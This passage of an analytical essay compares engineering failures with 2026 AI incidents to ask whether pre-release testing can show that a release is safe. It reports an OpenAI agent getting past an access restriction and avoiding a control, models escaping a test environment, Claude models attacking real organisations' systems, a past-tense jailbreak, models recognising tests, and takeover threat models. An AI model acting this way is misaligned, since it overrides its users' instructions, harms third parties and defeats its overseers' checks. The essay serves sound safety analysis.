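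In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of its input and influence what the person writes next. Evaluating the model in such conversations therefore requires a closed-loop test, in which a person or simulated user responds to it over many turns. A fixed list of questions, each asked once, would provide evidence about the first reply but very little about the hundredth.

OpenAI did not say how long its test conversations had been, at what length the safeguards weakened or how often they failed. In May 2025, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, it had described testing answers to questions about suicide and health but had not mentioned conversation length. The case probably meets the three tests, since there was real evidence that the safeguards worked in short conversations and they seem to have failed mainly in long ones. It is less clear what the company believed,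 because it wrote only that it had learned of the problem "over time". The announcement was as vague as the Army's warning to Patriot crews about "very long run times", which gave them no number to act on.

OpenAI later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer and more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported further gains on internal tests in which signs of risk emerged gradually. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others.

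These figures are hard to combine because a safe-response rate of 95% cannot rise by half. The later tests were probably harder than the earlier ones, or OpenAI calculated the improvement in another way. It gave no starting rate in May, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The test conversations were designed to be difficult, so they do not show how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use.

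The May update also addressed risks that build up across separate conversations. A request may look harmless by itself but worrying alongside something the same person wrote in an earlier conversation, and a test that uses one conversation at a time cannot include that history. OpenAI now has a model write short notes on earlier safety-relevant context, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious concern arises. The company still described recognising such gradual risks as a difficult, long-term challenge.

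### An OpenAI agent that kept trying

The length of a run also matters for agents, which can act on the world while they work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work unsupervised for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of its staff access to the model and monitored the results. The model behaved in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI withdrew access.

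One of the two assumptions behind the evaluations and controls was that a model would stop and report back when it met a restriction, as earlier models had done. The new model often kept looking for a way around it. In one exercise, its user had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for a public submission. It spent about an hour getting past a restriction on outside access and then submitted its work publicly. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it, so the withdrawal could not undo the disclosure.

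The other assumption was that a control could judge each action separately. OpenAI described a task in which each step could look acceptable by itself, but together the steps led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was avoiding a control.

Because the model was new, evidence about earlier models was a weak guide to it, just as the older version of the A320's computer was a weak guide to its successor. But the restrictions were components with a record. They had held against models that gave up easily, and presumably would have kept holding if they had not met one that didn't. In that respect, the case fits the definition well. It fits less well on what the people responsible believed, because a company that limits and monitors access presumably expects some surprises.

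OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gave no rates and noted that a replayed model does not always attempt the same thing again. It did not say how long the correction took, but it reported that staff had regained limited access several weeks before the report and that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

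That assurance covered OpenAI staff's use of one model. The report appeared on 20 July, and the next day OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

### Cybersecurity tests connected to the internet

The Hugging Face disclosure prompted another developer, Anthropic, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In each case the model was taking a test of its hacking ability, in which it had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's network. The model had been told that the environment was a simulation without internet access.

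The environment did have internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that ran the environment, knew this, because they had misunderstood each other. The instructions also did not say which systems the model could attack. That omission is fairly harmless in a sealed environment, where there is nothing else to reach. With the connection open, however, the instructions did not rule out real targets, and the statement that there was no internet access gave the model a reason to treat them as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later acknowledged that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

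In the incident Anthropic judged most serious, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was available.

Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. But the earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed nothing. Rep. Casar's office objected, in a congressional letter to the company, that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

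Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500, so occasional checks would probably have missed them. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its evaluations, and only afterwards.

Its own large search was also incomplete. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

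Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. The models, it said, had believed that the real systems were simulated. In a later and much longer assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed on the basis of the model's own statements. Its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, with the evidence in front of them altered. They reached different conclusions about each model:

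- **Claude Mythos 5**, which had published the malicious package, mostly carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** had stated in its reasoning that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It was much less likely to proceed when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.
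- **An internal research model** had stopped by itself on finding that its target was real, which Anthropic had presented in July as encouraging. In most of the reruns it continued, so the original result may have been luck.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in favour of continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task. It had reported milder forms of both, but had seen no warning of anything this severe in its pre-release checks. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this exercise, so the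 company was cautious about applying the result to real systems. In the incidents, the models reasoned as though real systems were part of a test, whereas researchers usually worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

According to Anthropic's later account, a tendency towards reckless behaviour was already there, and sealed environments had kept it from doing damage. The mechanical safeguard that Therac-25 lacked would have hidden its software errors in the same way. The incidents therefore fit the definition less clearly than they first seem to, even though Anthropic had been running such evaluations since February 2025 and believes that none of the harm would have happened in sealed environments. Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supports the later account. In August the institute reported that Mythos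 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions in a test where it had deliberately connected the model to the internet, so a misconfiguration cannot explain them.

Checking each environment's connections before the exercise would have exposed the open one, without anyone needing to predict what the model would do with it. Anthropic now asks its partners to make that check and to write limits as instructions rather than as descriptions of the environment, because those descriptions might turn out to be false.

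### How the failures came to light

| Case | How the failure came to light | Time to correction | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, power cut | In public, on the day | Service suspended during the power cut, software changes announced after three days | News reports and videos |
| Waymo, school buses | Waymo's monitoring, and reports that led to a federal investigation | Eight weeks for the recall, which regulators are still examining | NHTSA, NTSB and school districts |
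| GPT-4o update | Users' feedback and OpenAI's monitoring | Rollback began four days after the release started | Little about the tests |
| Long conversations | OpenAI learned of it "over time" | Still in progress in May 2026 | Outside experts reviewed some answers |
| OpenAI's long-running agent | Monitored use by staff | Not stated | Little beyond the public submission |
| Anthropic's evaluations | A search prompted by another company's disclosure | Evaluations stopped the day the search began, about three months after the earliest incident then known and six or seven after the January one | METR's investigation, agreed but not finished |

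The companies corrected failures fastest when many people could see them. Cars blocked streets in front of cameras, and many users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within a weekend. The evidence of Anthropic's incidents was in transcripts that nobody had read and in the systems of organisations that had not noticed them.

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts that embarrassed them, which is some reason to believe those accounts. But they mostly reported what their tests had missed without publishing the tests, so outsiders cannot judge how close the tests came to the conditions that caused the failures. Anthropic's revision also shows that a sincere first account can be too favourable. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the transcripts and question its staff for an initial eight weeks.

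The school-bus case has the strongest outside evidence. Waymo reported that it had corrected every affected car by 17 November 2025. Outsiders had reason to doubt this mainly because of the cameras on Austin's buses, the school districts' records and two federal agencies that were free to disagree with the company.

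## Whether these failures support an argument about AI deployment

The companies behind the AI failures had tested their systems beforehand, as had the makers of Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX. The resemblance suggests a general argument about releasing AI systems:

1. Developers release AI systems on evidence from a finite set of tested conditions.
2. Release brings operating conditions outside that set, and some of them affect how the system behaves.
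3. Good behaviour inside the tested conditions does not establish good behaviour outside them.
4. Some AI failures would do harm faster than anyone could correct it, or harm that nobody could undo.

If all four are true, passing pre-release tests is not enough to show that a release is safe.

The first three premises would apply to almost any product. Nobody tests a new kettle in every kitchen, and a customer may find a condition that makes it fail. The maker can accept this risk because a faulty kettle harms few people before a recall. The premise about harm means that developers of some AI systems cannot treat release as another test and fix problems as they appear.

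The argument does not show that failure is likely. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the example of a sip from a bottle of water. The drinker cannot learn from the mistake if the water contains a deadly poison, but it almost certainly does not. People drink untested water because they have other reasons to trust it. A developer may also have reasons besides test results to trust a system, such as knowledge of how it works or limits on what it can do.

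### Systems that have to work the first time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a much stronger conclusion. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 10*, they define aligning such a system as getting useful work from it reliably and without catastrophe. They compare this task with launching spacecraft and running nuclear reactors.

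Yudkowsky developed the comparison in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). One of his examples is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which gathered in the feed lines over 11 months and exploded when controllers brought the engine back into use. NASA had flown earlier probes, owned vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics almost exactly, but no ground test had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity. If this is right, Mars Observer, like Flight 501, failed under conditions that had not been tested.

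Yudkowsky's other main example shows that a project can contain many small attempts and still be a single try. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts designed around the lessons of the First World War. In 1940 Germany invaded through the Ardennes forest, faster than French commanders had calculated. France fought many battles and could survive losing some of them, but it could not lose the war and then rebuild its forts. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a company, which can redesign a shoe many times but cannot try again after going bankrupt.

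His reasoning about AI runs as follows:

1. Developers can learn safely only from AIs that could not kill everyone if they turned against people.
2. An AI in that position, if it reasons correctly, knows that it would fail, so it has little reason to try.
3. A superintelligence would be in a different position, because it could succeed.
4. The behaviour of the weaker AIs is therefore evidence from different conditions, and the conditions differ partly because the experiments are safe.

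Yudkowsky compares testing an AI before deployment to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The person may be exactly the same both times, but they would gain far more by stealing the billion.

Carlsmith reached a similar starting point by defining his terms more carefully. He called the ability to kill or disempower all humans a decisive strategic advantage, and the first moment when AIs have it the first critical try. Until then, people are safe whatever the AIs want, because any attempt would fail, but afterwards safety depends on what the AIs choose. Similarly, once a radiation machine loses its mechanical safeguard, its safety depends on its software alone.

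Carlsmith distinguished four ways in which AIs could have this advantage:

- One AI agent could take over by itself.
- Several agents could take over by coordinating, and would be able to coordinate.
- Several agents could take over without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
- Several agents could do so without coordinating even over a long period.

He thought people might well prevent the first by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. The second is harder to prevent, because defending against one powerful AI may require others. The two uncoordinated routes resemble common-cause failure. Suppose ten agents each had an independent 1% chance of seeking power in a given week. The chance that all ten would do so that week would be one in a hundred billion billion. But if they were copies of one model, and a war or a breakdown in public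 order gave them all the same opportunity, the chance could be close to 1%. The Ariane designers made the mistake of counting two identical navigation units as independent.

Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. Carlsmith noted that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing. They do it by practising in safer situations that are similar enough to teach them what they need. He thought the real worry was that nobody could practise this way with AI, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

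Much of the dispute over Yudkowsky's argument is about whether he has made that separate claim. According to comments on his 2026 post, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had earlier accused him of conflating "you must get it right on the first critical try" with "you cannot learn anything beforehand". One commenter thought the disagreement was about how much would carry over from weak AIs to strong ones, and that nothing in the post could settle this. A defender replied that Yudkowsky's concern had always been whether developers could learn enough, and that critics had wrongly replaced "enough" with "anything".

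Even so, the post's examples of Mars Observer and the Maginot Line show that serious preparation can fall short, but not how far short preparation for AI will fall. In his earlier list of difficulties, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed only that people would face the problem without the time and repeated attempts that usually make hard problems solvable, not that it was impossible. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on extended metaphor and offering no theory that data could refute. Defending her review in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier said she would have agreed that there was an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying, but she objected to the claim that no current plan could work. The four-premise argument is closer to her position than to the book's.

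### Gradual release and new conditions

A developer can shrink the gap between testing and use by releasing a system gradually. OpenAI calls its version of this iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company said it now expected a series of increasingly useful systems rather than a single moment when AI would suddenly become transformative. It argued that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

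A small release can test a model under conditions that were previously untested. Suppose a developer gives a new model to 1% of its users, who have a million conversations with it in a week. By the 3/n rule, any failure that happens more than about three times in a million conversations will very probably have occurred by the end of the week. Because the users are real, the trial also follows the operational profile more closely than a laboratory test usually does.

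A trial tests only the conditions present while it runs. A trial with a few cars would not have produced Waymo's backlog, and Knight's staged installation ended before the orders that triggered its fault arrived. A trial can also miss problems that occur only during an election or an earthquake, or after users discover a new trick.

Gradual release does not refute the conclusion that pre-release tests are insufficient. A company that releases a model to 1% of its users and watches for trouble before going further is acting as though its tests may have missed something. The objection instead challenges the claim that some harm cannot be corrected, since a small trial is a sensible way to find faults only if those faults are small.

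Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to the strong version in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He thought the book drew too sharp a line between today's systems and a superintelligence. AI abilities have grown quickly but continuously, and different skills pass the human level at different times. So he expected accidents of increasing size well before any that could kill everyone, and he expected defenders to have better AI too. He did not believe that an alignment method would work and then fail completely after one further training run, as it does in the book's story about an AI called Sable.

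Yudkowsky replied beneath Barak's post that continuous progress does not remove the gap between failures people can learn from and a failure that kills those who would have learned from it. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* argues that ability may grow smoothly, but if earlier versions were already hiding their aims, the first version that can win will behave very differently. Ariane 5 illustrates how a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. BH rose continuously with the rocket's horizontal speed until its value no longer fitted in 16 bits.

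Barak considered this sort of hidden failure possible but very unlikely. It would require a model to develop covert aims, care only about taking over, regard later models as its allies and wait several generations for one of them to act. It would also have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. A participant in the discussion of his post asked whether he would change his mind if scheming AIs were all allied, so that none minded which of them took over. The participant then described a case in which studying them would be hard:

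1. AIs above some level of ability, X, can hide their intentions reliably.
2. AIs can take over only at a much higher level, Y.
3. Researchers can catch and study schemers only below X.
4. The methods they develop have to go on working all the way up to Y.

How much a developer can learn from gradual release therefore depends on where X lies. If AIs try to deceive people long before they are good at it, researchers will see many clumsy attempts. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, expected something like this. An AI might also attempt a takeover with only a small chance of success because it expected more powerful AIs to replace it soon, and its failure would serve as a warning.

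The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 support Barak to some extent. The failures fell well short of catastrophe, and OpenAI's long-running model had written in its reasoning that it was avoiding a control. But Anthropic took about three months to find an incident recorded in its own transcripts, even though the model made no apparent effort to hide it. Developers can have a warning and fail to read it, as Knight did with its 97 e-mails. Barak allowed that people might explain such failures away, but in his view they would then have missed many chances, not had only one.

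### Gradual decline and equal test scores

The comparison with Ariane may exaggerate how abruptly an AI model fails. Ariane's navigation software had a sharp limit, whereas a neural network consists mostly of multiplications, additions and fairly smooth functions, so a small change in its input numbers usually produces a small change in its output. Its performance might therefore decline slowly as conditions move away from those tested, giving its developer time to notice.

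Performance sometimes declines only gradually when conditions change. When Williams and her colleagues replaced recent conversations with ones that were two or three years old, their forecasts became less accurate but not useless. But a change that seems small to a person may have a large effect on a model. In one of the experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety training. For an agent, a gradual change in probability can also lead to an abrupt result. If the chance that it deletes the wrong folder rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, each error still deletes the whole folder.

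A deeper difficulty is that two models can have the same test scores and behave differently in other conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes sets of models trained with the same data and method, varying only details such as the random numbers at the start of training. The models in each set did about equally well on the usual test, but their results varied much more on stress tests, such as blurred photographs or eye scans from a type of camera not included in the training data.

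D'Amour and colleagues explained the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Here β is the number of people each infected person infects per day, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Many pairs of values give the same growth rate. For example:

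| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per infected person per day (β) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Days infectious (D) | 10 | 3.3 |
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 30% | 9% |

A forecaster who had only the first weeks of data could fit both descriptions equally well, and more data from those weeks would not show which was right. But a hospital that planned for disease B would be overwhelmed by disease A. In machine learning, the test set is like those early weeks. Many models fit it, and the training procedure picks one without regard to how they differ on other data.

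These experiments used image classifiers and other systems much simpler than today's chatbots, so they are best read as an explanation of the problem. Newer evidence from language models is consistent with that explanation. The models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm made far more errors when giving advice, although their benchmark scores hardly changed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of most talk of AI catastrophe, describe an American tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its developer's checks, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

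In the epidemic example, a doctor who measured how long patients stayed infectious could tell the two diseases apart without waiting for the peak. Likewise, varied tests can distinguish models that look the same on a single test. According to the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, this was one of the philosopher William MacAskill's main arguments against the book. Developers can test AI models in a very wide range of situations, which nobody could do with the early hominids whose evolution the book uses as an analogy.

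For ordinary failures, that is a strong reply. It considerably reduces the number of untested conditions that matter, especially if the testers choose situations unlike those in the training data. It is weaker against the strong version of the argument, because Yudkowsky worries about a condition in which the AI really could take over, and no one can safely create that condition. Testers can simulate the opportunity, but the test's value then depends on whether the model mistakes the simulation for a real opportunity.

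### Correcting a failure after release

Software has an advantage over a rocket because its developer can often withdraw a bad version. OpenAI took about a day to replace its flattering model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society also has time to adapt, because AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Organisations are slow to change how they work, they say, and are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They recommend building resilience, the ability to limit and recover from accidents whose exact form nobody can foresee.

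How far this answers the argument depends on the speed of the harm compared with the speed of the correction. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested treating all his examples as problems of control, in which a system is lost if it goes off course faster than anyone can steer it back. For steady harm, a rough formula is:

total harm = harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to correct)

Knight lost about $10 million a minute for the 45 minutes its staff took to stop the fault. At a thousandth of that rate, it would have lost less than half a million dollars. Waymo took eight weeks to correct how its cars treated school buses, which was tolerable only because the violations had caused no collisions.

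Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption applies more to new uses than to updates of systems people already use. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update to ChatGPT's users in two days, and CrowdStrike sent its faulty rule to customers' computers without a staged release. Once a service is widely used, a fault can spread as fast as the next update. The 737 MAX was also a normal technology in their sense, with a strong regulator and cautious customers, but two crashes killed 346 people before the fleet was grounded. Grounding it did stop the crashes, which is the kind of recovery Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

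Some harm cannot be undone. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies others have downloaded, and OpenAI could withdraw its agent's public submission but could not make other participants forget the method. For the strong version, the worst case is an AI that prevents people from correcting it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a plan that accepts that developers may build or deploy a misaligned model. The plan prioritizes safeguards for catching the problem and changing course.

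Yudkowsky answers plans of this kind with the example of Viking 1, a lander that worked on Mars for six years. In November 1982 its engineers radioed it a software update to manage its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. Yudkowsky argues that being able to correct errors does not make a probe less remote, just as wings do not make an aeroplane weightless.

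The comparison with wings also works against him to some extent, because passengers rely on wings every day, which shows that a permanent hazard can be reliably controlled. However, aircraft makers achieved that reliability over many decades by learning from fatal crashes. If an AI disabled the means of correcting it, its developers might not have a similar chance to learn from failures.

MacAskill, who is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, put the chance of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and said he had elsewhere given a range of 1% to 10%. In his comment on Bensinger's post, he recommended pursuing many partial measures at once, including ways to slow AI progress at critical moments. His main objection was to the book's certainty. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all present work, even with help from AI and extra time, would fall short.

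Another commenter asked the opposite question, how anyone could be confident that the work would be enough. Both questions are fair, but they test different claims. Someone who says that building a superintelligence will kill everyone has to show that the work will fail, while someone who says that a release is safe has to show that the work will succeed. There is a wide range of uncertainty between these claims, and the four-premise argument is only that a developer who passes the tests is still somewhere in that range. MacAskill's own estimate of the risk is higher than would be acceptable for an airliner.

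### Limits that nobody can read, and tests that a model can recognise

AI models may be harder to test than Flight 501's navigation unit, partly because nobody can work out their limits by inspecting them. Ariane's engineers could tell from the code which conversions might fail and at what value, and they listed them. No comparable list exists for a language model. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of weights, and no single weight marks the point at which it stops refusing a dangerous request.

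Barak thinks people make too much of this difference. Microsoft Windows has grown over decades to tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody fully understands it, which is why people still discover serious security flaws in it. Even so, people use it and its makers can change it. This is a good reason not to assume that readable code is understood. But once investigators suspected CrowdStrike's program, which was also readable, they could find the exact line that failed and prove that the correction worked. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could offer only an early assessment of how several training changes had combined.

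When Barak asked what evidence would change his critics' expectations, one of them said a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small. This is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it is tiny by present standards. Researchers who study the inner workings of models hope eventually to see problems developing inside a model before they show in its behaviour. Ariane is a reason to be somewhat modest about this hope, because the limit on BH could have been found, but nobody compared it with the new trajectory.

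The other difference is that a language model may recognise a test, from its wording or from an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave, and then behave better than it otherwise would. A rocket cannot react to being tested, so the navigation unit would have failed in a ground test as it did in flight, and it did fail that way when the inquiry board simulated the flight.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to study how models behave when they recognise a test, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). In one experimental training run at OpenAI, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also trained models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In tests, this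 cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But when the researchers varied how much the models' reasoning treated a situation as a test, they found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

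A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it does not suspect a test and never does so when it suspects one. The tests will then understate the true rate by a factor that depends on how many of them the model recognises:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Rate the tests show | True rate divided by rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98% | 1.02 |
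| 20.6% | 0.79% | 1.26 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 100% | 0% | No limit |

At 20.6% the distortion is small compared with the other errors in such forecasts. It becomes serious only when the model recognises nearly every test, but then it worsens very quickly. More tests would not help if the model recognised all of them. The 3/n rule would also set the upper bound on the failure rate too low. If a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 90% of them, only about 100 passes are informative, so the bound for real use is 3%, not 0.3%.

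The calculation assumes a known rate at which the model recognises tests. Written reasoning gives only a lower bound on that rate, because a model can react to a sign of testing without mentioning it. Believing it is in a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems while reasoning as though the targets were part of an exercise. In both situations, tests differ from real use in something the model takes into account, so its behaviour in one is a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

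### Failures as a biased sample

Barak raised an objection that applies to most of the cases described so far. He noted that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss reactor and spacecraft accidents but never mention the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. Nobody convenes an inquiry board when a reused component works on a new rocket. Most reuse almost certainly succeeds, or companies would have stopped relying on it. Yudkowsky himself grants that probes built with NASA's methods work more often than not.

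A list of failures is not enough to calculate a failure rate. Eight failures in 20 cases of reuse would be a rate of 40%, while eight in 20,000 would be 0.04%. The eight investigation reports would read the same either way, so these cases do not show how likely the next AI release is to go wrong.

The bias also makes it harder to tell which practices are dangerous. Ariane's engineers left the real navigation units out of their closed-loop tests, and the rocket was lost. Other projects may have made the same choice for the same reasons without harm. Measuring how much the choice raises the risk would require comparing projects that made it with projects that did not, including those in both groups that never made the news.

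One counterexample is enough to show that good behaviour inside the tested conditions does not establish good behaviour outside them, so the objection does not affect that claim. The same software that worked on Ariane 4 failed on Ariane 5. The objection also does not affect the accounts of how failures can happen. One company can know a limit while another knows the condition that will exceed it, and a backup can share the fault of the unit it protects. A developer can check for these weaknesses without knowing how common they are.

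Selection can also make failures look rarer than they are. Airline crashes are hard to hide, and independent boards investigate them. But AI failures can go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic's did, and developers decide which ones to disclose, so similar incidents elsewhere may be unknown.

Estimating the danger of a future AI therefore requires evidence about AI. Barak described the task as using one generation of models to predict how the next will behave, and developers can check each prediction when the next generation arrives. One of his critics said present models should almost never fail at tasks that test their alignment and are within their abilities, such as not deleting users' code and not lying in their reasoning. The agents of 2026 do not yet meet this harder standard.

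## Which safeguards limit such failures, and which carry over to AI

Even careful tests miss some conditions, so engineers also prepare for failures in use. They add backups, rely on human operators, set automatic limits, release new versions gradually and specify the conditions in which a system may run. AI developers use some version of each, and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards after the incidents of July 2026.

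### Backups that fail together

Two units that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together only once in a million if their failures are independent. Now suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that stops both at once, such as a fault in a program they share:

1. The shared cause stops both units on a tenth of 1/1,000 of uses, or once in 10,000.
2. The remaining failures coincide by chance less than once in a million uses.
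3. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as the first calculation predicts.

A third unit with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would still stop all three once in 10,000 uses. On Flight 501 the two navigation units were identical, so they shared practically any software error.

Giving the backup a separately written program seems the obvious remedy. In N-version programming, a computer runs several such programs and uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986 by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, describes an experiment that tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without consulting one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar signals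 whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been tested on several million.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 joint failures.

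In the published counts, the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. A backup would therefore have cut failures by a factor of more than 50, compared with nearly 2,000 if the programs had failed independently.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

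The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications and did not show N-version programming to be useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their programs would do little to reduce shared failures.

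Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing many versions of a program. Developers also use one model to check another's work, which helps only if the checker does not make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

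Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, for people as well as for models. It is more worrying that accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even after the researchers allowed for shared makers, similar sizes and common designs. When they used one model to mark another's answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers it would have given. The effect was strongest for models from the same maker.

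Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With 100 such judges, the result would be only 4.6, and no number of them could raise it above 4.8. Changing the kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models built for marking work, and the language models repeated nearly all of the specialised models' confident errors. The study tested only two specialised models, which is too few to settle the matter.

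Safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to share a weakness. A blocked network connection and a model that reads an agent's reasoning can both fail, but probably not for the same reason. OpenAI described its protections as several such layers in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and said the attack on Hugging Face had shown that it could not rely on isolated test environments alone.

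### Human operators and approval

An operator can stop a failure only by noticing it, understanding it and using a working control before the harm is done. The 737 MAX crews had very little time and faced several misleading alerts. Knight Capital's staff noticed the growing positions at once but took 45 minutes to stop them.

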